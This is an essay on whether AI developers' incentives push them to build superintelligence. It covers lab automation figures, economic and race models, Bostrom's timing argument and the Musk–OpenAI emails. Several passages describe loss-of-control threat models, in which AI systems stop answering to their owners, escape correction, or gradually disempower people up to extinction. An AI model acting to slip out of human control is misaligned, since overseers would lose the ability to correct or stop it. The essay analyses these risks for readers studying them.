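# Are AI developers building their own replacements? Self-interest, fear of losing control and how powerful people respond to superintelligence

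## What it would mean for AI's builders to be replaced

A handful of companies are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that can do most of the thinking people do for a living, including the work of building AI. Companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are called frontier laboratories. Some of their leaders expect to reach superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field of thought. Several of these leaders are still building it even though they think it could kill everyone.

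Pillay's 2025 *Time* article, *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders*, includes several statements by AI's builders. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, put the chance of human "annihilation" by AI at 20%. In 2015, the year he helped found OpenAI, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In May 2023 Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yet by 2025 Altman and Musk also expected that within about four years their systems would do most laptop work at least as well as people.

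Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warned in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that automating AI research could cause humanity to lose control of superhuman systems. Co-authors Jakub Pachocki and Jack Clark work at OpenAI and Anthropic respectively, and both companies are trying to automate that research.

Not every leader holds both beliefs. Sundar Pichai of Google said in February 2025 that the biggest risk could be missing out, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about human-level AI arriving quickly. If they meant it, their conduct needs no special explanation. Pillay's article gives several explanations for the others. Amodei himself points to a race in which humanity may lose control if AI is built too fast, but authoritarian countries could win if it is built too slowly. Helen Toner of Georgetown University sees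 hard-nosed business logic behind the idealistic statements. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, suspects wishful thinking about whether anyone can control a superintelligence.

These accounts predict different things. If Amodei is right, a builder would slow down once rivals verifiably did the same. If Toner is right, it would slow down only if doing so were in its interest. On Tegmark's account, we should watch how builders react to evidence that control is failing, assuming they let themselves see it.

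### Work, judgement, power and survival

How much AI developers should fear being replaced depends on what they would lose. "Replacement" covers at least four kinds of loss, and a person can suffer one while gaining from another.

AI has gone furthest in replacing researchers' labour. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, one employee says they haven't written any code for about five months. Another says that on days when everything works, "I can't help but think nothing I do matters".

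Favaro and Clark describe a career at Anthropic as moving from doing tasks that someone else has specified, to designing the approach, to deciding which problems are worth the effort. Executives spend their days on that last kind of judgement, where AI is weakest. In one relevant test, Anthropic staff took 129 moments from real research sessions in which the human had taken an unhelpful detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked for a better next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, acted as judge. It preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. But Anthropic picked those moments because the human had chosen badly. On 127 other moments, where the human's move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about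 20% of the time. Choosing the next step in a debugging session is also very different from choosing a company's strategy.

Owners and rulers do not lose power merely because a machine is cleverer than they are, since their power is not a skill. Many shareholders own companies they could not run. Owners and rulers lose power if the AI stops answering to them, or if a rival with better AI overwhelms them and takes it. Chan and colleagues worry about such a rival. They argue that checks on power work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the rest. They add that automating key functions of the state could reduce how much human cooperation anyone needs to seize or consolidate power. A ruler who now depends on soldiers and officials might therefore welcome AI replacing their labour.

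The last kind of replacement concerns humanity's place. Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or overrule AI systems. Chan and colleagues describe its extreme as the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. People might also hand over their authority willingly and gradually. A handover can have the same result, but somebody has to agree to each step.

These losses don't always happen together. Suppose a founder owns a tenth of a laboratory worth $500 billion. Its AI turns out to run the company better than he does, the board gives it his job, and the company doubles in value. He is out of work but $50 billion richer. If his shares carry enough votes, he is also more powerful, because the company he controls can now do more. But if people lose control of the AI, no court can enforce his rights as a shareholder, and he is in the same position as the office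 cleaner. A junior researcher at the same laboratory with little or no stock is much worse off than the founder, because they lose their job with little compensation and face the same danger if people lose control.

So interests differ among the elite, meaning the people whose choices steer AI (founders and heads of laboratories, their senior researchers, large owners, corporate executives and political leaders). But they are all exposed to loss of control, as is everyone else.

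### From automated research to runaway progress

How long our founder could enjoy his $50 billion depends on how quickly the automation of research leads to the rest. The link is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which in turn builds still better AI. Anthropic reserves the term for AI that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, and says it has not reached that point.

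Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems that can do research add to the research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems, which add to it again. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on the returns to research effort, or *r*, which weighs the growth of the automated workforce against the growing difficulty of finding good ideas. After full automation, progress fades over time if *r* is below 1, continues at the same rate if *r* is exactly 1, and accelerates for as long as *r* stays above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If *r* stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed progress, its pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, and a year's worth of today's progress would then take about five weeks.

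That condition is far from certain. The estimates rest on limited historical data and assume that AI has already taken over all of the research. Experiments also need computing power, and if they need proportionally more of it as models grow, the little data available suggests that better software alone could not produce the explosion. Training runs can also take three months or more, regardless of the researchers' ability. Chan and colleagues acknowledge all this but still conclude that the possibility deserves urgent attention, which seems fair because nobody has good measurements of the bottlenecks.

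### How far the laboratories have automated their own work

Most of the detailed public figures come from Anthropic. In May 2026, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because counting lines measures quantity and not quality.

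Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can do research, which involves more than writing code. It gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In roughly a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between what the weak supervisor achieves alone and what the strong model achieves when trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

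In September Anthropic followed this with an R&D Automation Index, which covers all of its AI research and development. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26% of the work as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI does large chunks under close direction, and no measured area had reached AL5.

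Some of that leap comes from how the tasks were rated. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude then studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level, so the ratings come from the same family of models that did the work. A threshold also exaggerates change, because when nearly all the work is already at AL3 or higher, a moderate improvement can move many tasks into AL4 within a few months.

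OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance both deep learning and alignment (the work of making AI do what people intend), and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the company as "making strong progress" toward it. Chan and colleagues quote statements from OpenAI and Google that describe AI as present in nearly all their technical work, but these don't include a percentage to compare with Anthropic's, and all three companies are reporting on themselves.

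It is harder to establish whether the automation makes AI improve faster, and Anthropic's estimates have varied. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that in the private version, Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. The technical document for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, estimated at least 1.5 times, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The figure for a later model, Haiku 5.5, was 1.7, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

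The one outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, and Anthropic let its researchers examine internal data and interview staff for eleven weeks. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Infobae, they guessed that AI accounts for around 80% of the acceleration. By simple arithmetic, AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one, which is closer to Anthropic's August wording than the headlines suggest. METR nonetheless judged that the August report understated the acceleration overall,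 according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's text and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated their answers as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

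On September 12, in the middle of METR's investigation, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. His company was then moving at about double its old pace, and by November it was preparing a public share offering that could be the largest ever.

One can read that as hypocrisy, as a response to competitive pressure, or as a sincere warning from someone well informed, and no single kind of evidence will decide between these readings. Economic arguments can show what a person with given interests ought to do, but not whether any actual founder thinks that way. Chief executives who speak in public have investors, regulators and possible recruits in the audience. Private emails and testimony are more candid, but litigants and reporters choose which of them the public sees. Surveys and interviews reach only the people who agree to answer, and a change in the wording of a question can shift the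 result. Experiments that test AI as a manager have to simplify the manager's job. Conduct is the hardest evidence to fake, but it rarely reveals the motive. A laboratory that holds back a model may fear a catastrophe or a lawsuit, or may just have a product that isn't ready.

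## What self-interest predicts

People who profit from the status quo have a reason to dislike an invention that would change it. Economists have worked out when that reason is strong enough to keep them from building the invention, and when they will build it anyway.

### Why newcomers are keener to innovate

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer does. The monopolist gains only the new profit minus the profit it already earns, while the newcomer gains all of the new profit. Economists call this the replacement effect, because the monopolist partly replaces its own profit.

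Suppose a software company earns $10 billion a year. It could build an AI product that would make its existing software obsolete and earn $12 billion, but developing it would cost the equivalent of $4 billion a year. It would spend $4 billion to gain $2 billion, so it doesn't build the product. A start-up building the same product would have to compete with the older company and would earn only $5 billion, but all of that would be new income, so it goes ahead.

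Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed in 1982 how the threat of entry reverses this. Suppose competition from the start-up would cut the older company's profit from $10 billion to $3 billion. If the older company builds first, it earns $12 billion instead of $3 billion. That $9 billion gain is larger than the $5 billion the start-up stands to make. The older company has the stronger incentive whenever one monopolist earns more than two competitors together, which is usually true because competition lowers prices.

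The older company's choice therefore depends on how likely it thinks the start-up is to go ahead. If that chance is *r*, the company gains 2 + 7*r* billion dollars by building, which covers the $4 billion cost once *r* is above about 29%. The company may build the product even if it wishes nobody had thought of it.

OpenAI and Anthropic started with no older business for AI to destroy, so Arrow's effect never held them back. Google had search advertising to lose, but by Gilbert and Newbery's reasoning it had to build AI anyway once others were doing so. Both arguments concern a company's profit, and the people who run the company may have different interests. A hired chief executive whose job is taken over by AI loses a salary, which shareholders don't, but that loss would hardly matter to a founder with a $50 billion stake.

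### When rulers block a technology

*Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) extends Arrow's idea from profit to political power. Some rulers have opposed growth even though it would give them more to tax. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that a new technology can enrich a ruler's rivals or unsettle the country, and a ruler who loses power gets none of the extra revenue. Nobody can credibly promise to compensate him, because he couldn't enforce the promise once he had lost power.

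In their model, a ruler decides whether to adopt a technology that raises output, and the citizens then decide whether to keep him. Adopting it makes people richer, which gives them a reason to keep him, but it also erodes whatever made him hard to remove. He has to weigh higher revenue against a possibly lower chance of staying in power.

Suppose the technology would raise a ruler's revenue by 10%, from 100 to 110, but shrink his advantage over challengers to two-fifths of what it would otherwise be. A ruler with no advantage has a 50% chance of keeping power if he adopts it and a 40% chance if he doesn't, so he adopts it. A moderately secure ruler has a 70% chance if he adopts it and a 90% chance if he blocks it, so his expected revenue is 77 if he adopts it and 90 if he blocks it, and he blocks it. A ruler so entrenched that nobody can remove him adopts it and collects the extra 10%.

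Acemoglu and Robinson use this pattern to explain the nineteenth century. American politicians faced too much political competition to block industry. Britain's landed aristocracy felt secure enough to let industry grow, as did Germany's in the second half of the century. The rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary controlled their political systems but feared losing them, so they resisted industrialisation, and Russia's rulers even resisted railways. A foreign threat can lead rulers to accept industry, because a backward country is easier to invade. Russia's rulers turned to industry after losing the Crimean War, and Japan's did so when Western powers threatened them. The Russian elite had been right to worry, since industry brought unrest to the cities and then the revolution of 1905.

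This evidence comes from only a handful of countries, and Acemoglu and Robinson knew how each case had turned out when they interpreted it. It's also hard to tell how secure an aristocracy felt except by looking at what it did. The British case does support one of their central claims, that elites mind losing power more than losing money. British landowners supported industrialisation even though it hurt the value of their land. As long as they held power, they could use it to take a share of the gains.

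Founders of frontier laboratories most resemble the American politicians. They face fierce competition and would soon fall behind if they stopped. Their power also comes from AI, so they have no older position for it to undermine. Large owners are closer to the British aristocracy. Their property is safe as long as the state protects it, and they can sell shares in companies that AI will ruin and buy shares in those it will enrich. An owner who can't easily sell, such as a family with a translation business, has Arrow's reason to resist.

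An elected president faces competition at home and rivals abroad, and both push towards adopting AI. In this model, an autocrat with a moderately secure hold on power is the ruler most likely to block a technology. But he has foreign rivals too, and AI that replaces his soldiers and officials might make him safer.

The comparison with railways fails if nobody can control a superintelligence. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a ruler who loses power loses it to other people, and adopting a technology protects him against a foreign enemy who already has it. A ruler who builds a superintelligence nobody can control would lose power even if it held off the enemy.

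### How a race affects safety

Competition also affects how carefully people build. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

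Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards that rival. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at an enmity of 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take *n* teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. Capability ranges from 0 to μ, so a large μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. If a team lowers its safety *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth *se*, the chance that its AI works multiplied by how much it minds a rival winning. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/*n*. It stops cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

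*s* = μ / (*en*)

or at complete safety if that figure is 1 or more. Adding teams lowers safety because each team then has a smaller chance of winning anyway, so it has less to lose by being reckless.

Knowing more about capability makes the race more dangerous still. If enmity is 1 and capability ranges from 0 to 2, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
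|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that learns it is weak has little to lose by taking risks. When every team's capability is public, the leader can see how close the runner-up is, and it cuts safety just enough that the runner-up would gain nothing by cutting further. If the lead is narrow, the leader keeps very few safety precautions.

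Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions. If skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to beat a large field. When enmity is low and skill matters little, teams can also be safer knowing everyone's capability than knowing only their own. The most practical lesson from the model is to merge teams and build trust between them. Secrecy about capability usually also helps, but it makes trust harder to build.

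Laboratories now publish benchmark scores with each new AI system, so they are nearer to the bottom row of the table than the top. McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions by saying that the details might show others how to go faster. That fits this reasoning, but one would expect the same defence from any company with trade secrets. The model is also crude. It has a single winner, every team agrees about the danger, and safety work always slows a team down. In practice, some safety work may help a laboratory win if its customers want reliable products.

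### A founder's choice

Every team in that model competes, but a founder could also stay out. Suppose a founder is deciding whether to build superintelligence. He puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if he builds it (*p*) and at 25% if a rival does (*q*), because he trusts his own team slightly more. He values winning at 7 (*W*), a rival's safe success at 5 (*S*), a world where nobody builds it at 6 (*N*) and catastrophe at 0. If *r* is the chance that a rival builds it when he abstains, he should build when

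(1 − *p*)*W* > *r*(1 − *q*)*S* + (1 − *r*)*N*

Building is worth 0.8 × 7, or 5.6. If he is 90% sure that a rival would go ahead without him, abstaining is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 5 + 0.1 × 6, or 3.975, so he builds. If he knew that no rival would, abstaining would be worth 6, so he would stop. He builds whenever *r*, the probability that a rival would go ahead, is above about 0.18. He would therefore welcome a binding agreement to stop, but he won't stop alone, even though he thinks his own project has a one-in-five chance of ending in catastrophe.

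New evidence of danger might not change his mind. Suppose his estimate of *p*, his own chance of causing a catastrophe, rises, but he always thinks a rival would be five percentage points more dangerous. With *r* at 0.9, he keeps building until *p* reaches 85%. He would respond much sooner to evidence that his rivals were stopping.

A lot also depends on how much the founder wants to win. If he values winning at more than 7.5, building is better for him than a world where nobody builds, and he would break any agreement he could get away with breaking. That would fit Toner's explanation of the race. In Amodei's explanation, a founder mainly fears his rivals, so he would keep to the agreement even if cheating were easy.

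The example is simplified. Building doesn't guarantee winning, and a founder can also choose to build more slowly. His decision to build may persuade others to do the same, so he partly controls *r*. He also has to estimate *p*, *q* and *r*. If he wants to build, it is convenient to believe that his rivals are unstoppable and careless, and every founder can believe this about the others. A founder's fear of rivals can therefore be sincere and still come from motivated reasoning, which means reaching the belief that suits one's interests and then looking for reasons to support it.

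His choice also depends on what he thinks AI will be able to do. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, divide expert opinion into three camps. Believers in dominance think that whoever builds superintelligence first will be able to overpower everyone else. Believers in extinction think that humanity will lose control of it and probably die out. Believers in replacement expect AI to take over much of people's work but to leave states and economies standing. Here is how our founder's sums might look in each camp:

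| What he believes | What changes in the example | Building | Abstaining, *r* = 0.9 | Abstaining, *r* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | Nothing | 5.6 | 3.975 | 6 |
| Dominance | A rival's success is worth only 1 | 5.6 | 1.275 | 6 |
| Extinction | *p* and *q* are both 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.825 | 6 |
| Replacement | *p* and *q* are both 0 | 7 | 5.1 | 6 |

If he believes in dominance, he would still stop under an agreement, but only if he were more than 92% sure that his rivals were keeping it, compared with 82% in the original example. If he believes in extinction, he stops even when his rivals probably won't, because the small chance that nobody builds superintelligence is worth more to him than a prize he almost certainly wouldn't live to enjoy. If he believes in replacement, he has no reason to pause.

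Few AI developers fit neatly into one camp. Amadori and colleagues class essays by Altman and Amodei under "replacement", although both signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. They also list Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe, including catastrophe caused by deliberate misuse. Two of the four authors work at ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, so the people they classify might not accept the labels.

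### The argument from mortality

Our founder rated a world without superintelligence a comfortable 6. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that such a world isn't safe either, because everyone now alive will die in it. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness.

Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live, and that a successful superintelligence would give everyone the mortality rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which means a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, building it lengthens the average life as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

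This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%. It also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Bostrom's more detailed models discount future years by 3% annually, and applying that rate to the simple comparison lowers the threshold to about 44%.

Bostrom doesn't recommend launching at a risk of 97%, since waiting could be better still. During each year of delay, people die of ordinary causes, but researchers have more time to make AI safer. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth every year, his basic formula gives an ideal wait of about nine years, by which time the risk is just under 19%. If it starts at 20%, the ideal wait is about eight months. His slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", means moving quickly to the point where AI is ready to launch and then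 being prepared to pause briefly, because safety researchers would learn fastest when they could study the real system.

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster economic growth. Notes from Markus Academy (2023) on a talk by Jones describe his simplest model. A planner acting for society chooses how many years to use an AI that speeds up growth but may cause extinction, and tries to maximise the chance of survival multiplied by the satisfaction people get from what they consume. If the growth rate and the annual risk are constant, it is worth continuing for as long as

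growth rate ÷ annual risk > value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption

The right-hand side rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them while staying alive matters just as much. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% annual risk of extinction, and people today value a year of life at six times a year's consumption. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, the planner uses the AI for 40 years and accepts a 33% chance of extinction. If satisfaction levels off faster (a coefficient of risk aversion of 2 instead of 1), the planner stops after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%.

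*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) supports Jones's conclusion that when the coefficient is above 1, a planner should tolerate very little risk of extinction, however much AI speeds up growth. But as Bostrom points out, Jones's planner accepts far more risk if AI also reduces mortality.

Neither argument gives founders in particular a reason to hurry. Jones's reasoning implies that billionaires should be among the most cautious people, because more money can hardly improve their lives. Bostrom's implies that the old, the sick and the poor should want an early launch, while people who are comfortable now should prefer to wait. A healthy founder of forty can wait decades for the technology to become safer. Bostrom mentions glory, profit and influence as reasons some people might want to go faster. If founders are more eager than everyone else, those motives seem a better explanation than fear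 of death.

A selfish founder may still accept more risk than humanity should. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to accept even higher risks. Someone who thinks only of himself considers the few decades he has left, but not the future generations that humanity would also lose.

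Bostrom leaves those later generations out on purpose, and in a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he acknowledges that finding the best timing overall would mean considering more than he does. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom is angry about the omission. He also thinks most people alive today would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. Haggstrom wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he points out that Bostrom never mentions consent.

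The point about consent weakens the comparison with surgery. A patient accepts the risk of an operation for himself, whereas a founder would accept a risk for eight billion people. Bostrom could reply that people who never agreed to a delay would also die because of it. But they would die of diseases that no founder gave them, and most people think failing to save someone is less bad than killing them. A founder who cares only about himself has no reason to act on these arguments, so other people would have to stop him.

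### Whether owners would keep their power

If our founder builds superintelligence and survives, he still has to keep what he has won. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, argues that owners would do very well. At present, machines need workers. When owners build more factories, they compete for staff, wages rise, and some of the gain goes to labour. If AI and robots can do every job, additional capital no longer pushes wages up, and nearly all income goes to the people who own the machines. Suppose capital now earns 40% of a country's income. Someone who owns a thousandth of the capital gets 0.04% of that income. After full automation, he would get close to 0.1% of a much larger income.

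Owners might gain politically too. Amadori and colleagues describe what Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the "intelligence curse". Rulers who can live off oil don't much need a productive, educated population, so they have less reason to give people schools or freedoms. Similarly, if owners of capital can create wealth by renting AI workers, people in rich countries could lose the leverage they get from being essential to the economy.

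*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that owners could end up as powerless as everyone else. In its account, economies and states serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what anyone wants, and people can lose their influence without any AI staging a coup. That includes shareholders. If AI runs the company, enforces its contracts and guards its data centres, their ownership lasts only as long as the AI respects it.

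Owners may also give their control away. A company whose owner checks every decision its AI makes will tend to lose business to one whose owner doesn't. Amadori and colleagues list this kind of reliance on AI as one way humanity might lose control of superintelligence, and they expect it especially where competition is strong.

Both sides can agree that owners' incomes would rise. They disagree about whether a legal right still protects someone who does nothing that anyone needs. Heirs and absentee landlords have lived off property for centuries without being useful, which counts in favour of Trammell and Patel. But the judges, police and soldiers who protected that property were humans with their own reasons to uphold the law.

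Acemoglu and Robinson's reasoning about elites also gives owners reason to worry. People who hold political power can redistribute wealth to themselves, so a rich person without power depends on their restraint. A government that controlled the strongest AI could take a founder's shares at any time. The founder would therefore want to control the AI himself, which is possible only if humans can control it.

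An owner could accept the argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* and still keep investing. Automation would raise his income long before it weakened his position, and delaying by a year would cost him that year's profit and do very little to protect his power.

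## What founders said in private

OpenAI's founders fell out over who should control superintelligence before the company was two years old. They called it artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most mental work. Their emails became public after one of them, Elon Musk, sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman in 2024. He accused them of abandoning the nonprofit mission he had funded. The trial opened in Oakland, California, on April 28, 2026, and Musk, Altman, Brockman and OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, testified.

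The founders had plenty of reasons to slant their testimony. Musk wanted the defendants to pay OpenAI's nonprofit up to $150 billion and wanted Altman and Brockman removed from their jobs, as Ruwitch reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers picked out old messages that made Musk look power-hungry, while Musk's lawyers argued that Altman and Brockman were after personal profit. The emails are better evidence than the testimony because the founders wrote them years before the lawsuit. But they wrote them to persuade one another, and the public has mostly seen the ones that helped one side's case.

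### Musk's quarrel with Larry Page

Musk traces OpenAI's founding to an insult from Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports Musk's testimony that he met Page in 2015 and that Page predicted AI would bring utopia. Musk thought Page wasn't taking the risks seriously. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026) quotes Musk as testifying that he asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page answered this would be fine as long as AI survived. Musk said Page then called him a "speciesist" for caring about humans more than AI.

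If Page meant it, he believed in AI succession, the view that AI taking humanity's place would be acceptable or good. Warnings about extinction wouldn't slow down someone with that view. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues assumes that no team sees any value in a disaster, so a team with no rivals has no reason to skimp on safety. That reasoning fails for an owner who doesn't mind the disaster. Musk would then have had good reason to worry about Google even if it had no rivals.

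But this is Musk's memory of a conversation eleven years earlier, and he described it while suing OpenAI, the company he says it inspired. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* calls it an "oft-told story", so he didn't make it up for the jury, though people also embellish stories as they retell them. Page could have been joking, or making a narrower point about machines that have feelings. Musk also testified that he met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, asked whether anyone but Musk had ever claimed that the meeting was about AI safety.

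Musk gave a more ordinary reason for the end of his relationship with Page. He said Page never spoke to him again after he recruited Sutskever, a star researcher whom Page and his Google co-founder Sergey Brin had tried hard to keep.

### A rival to Google

On May 25, 2015, Altman emailed Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, a collection of messages from court filings published by the newsletter Internal Tech Emails, includes the exchange.

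He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he then ran, and thought he could attract many of the top 50 or so researchers. The technology would belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit, but the staff would be paid like start-up employees if the project worked. He also promised to support all regulation "aggressively". Musk replied that evening that it was "probably worth a conversation".

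Altman faced the founder's choice between building and abstaining, and he put the chance that somebody else would build close to 100%. But a rival's determination to build isn't enough to justify building. The founder in the earlier example valued building at 5.6 and a world where nobody builds at 6. If he doesn't mind who wins and thinks his rival is exactly as careful as he is, then abstaining gets him the same 5.6 when the rival builds and 6 when nobody does, so he never gains by building.

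Altman's argument works only if Google would be a worse owner than the people he had in mind. He gave no reason for this in that email, perhaps because his reader already agreed. Roytburg says Altman and Musk spent weeks discussing their fear that profit-seeking giants, above all Google, would control AI. Musk told the court that Google had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent" and that he wanted a "counterpoint", according to ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). He thought the opposite of Google would be an open-source nonprofit.

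Altman may have been right that nobody could stop AI. But he dismissed the possibility of stopping it in a single sentence, and he didn't suggest testing it by asking Google or anyone else to hold back. His conclusion was also convenient, because he was about to ask a rich man to help him start an AI laboratory. The email is consistent with both sincere fear and motivated reasoning, and could easily have come from both.

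### The fight over control in 2017

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in December 2015, with Musk as its main funder. According to OpenAI's 2024 account, the founders concluded in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year for computing power, far more than they thought a nonprofit could raise. That July, Sutskever told Musk that they had reason to believe AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware", according to emails that OpenAI selected and published during the dispute. The founders agreed that they needed a for-profit company, then argued about who would run it. Musk wanted majority control and the job of chief executive.

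On September 20, Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. They wrote that the structure under negotiation could give Musk "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them he didn't want to control the final AGI, but they said he had shown during the talks how much control mattered to him. He had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he said he hated the job.

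Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, could create one. He had already said so in 2016, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*. Sutskever and Brockman shared his fear and applied the same reasoning to him, writing that it was "a bad idea to create a structure where you could become a dictator", especially when they could design one that prevented this.

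Musk's partners expected him to change his mind as the company got closer to AGI, even if he was being honest about his intentions. Musk had told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, because a company on its way to AGI would matter far more than any individual in it. Acemoglu and Robinson describe a similar problem with rulers, who can't trust a promise of compensation that they would be too weak to enforce. Musk's partners couldn't trust his promise to give up control, because by the time he had to keep it, he would be too powerful for them to enforce it.

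Sutskever and Brockman also criticised themselves for letting the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. They said they hadn't pushed on control because they thought their equity was good enough, and they compared this to AI experts who ignore safety because they don't really believe they will build AGI. This admission, made to the people they were negotiating with, is about as close as the emails come to direct evidence of motivated reasoning. It may also have been tactful, since they were about to accuse their biggest donor of wanting absolute power.

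They had doubts about Altman too. They credited him with standing up to Musk when they had been ready to give way. But they said they couldn't fully trust his judgement, because his reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing. They asked whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. This part of the email is at least as awkward for OpenAI as the passage about dictatorship is for Musk, and Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* focuses on it.

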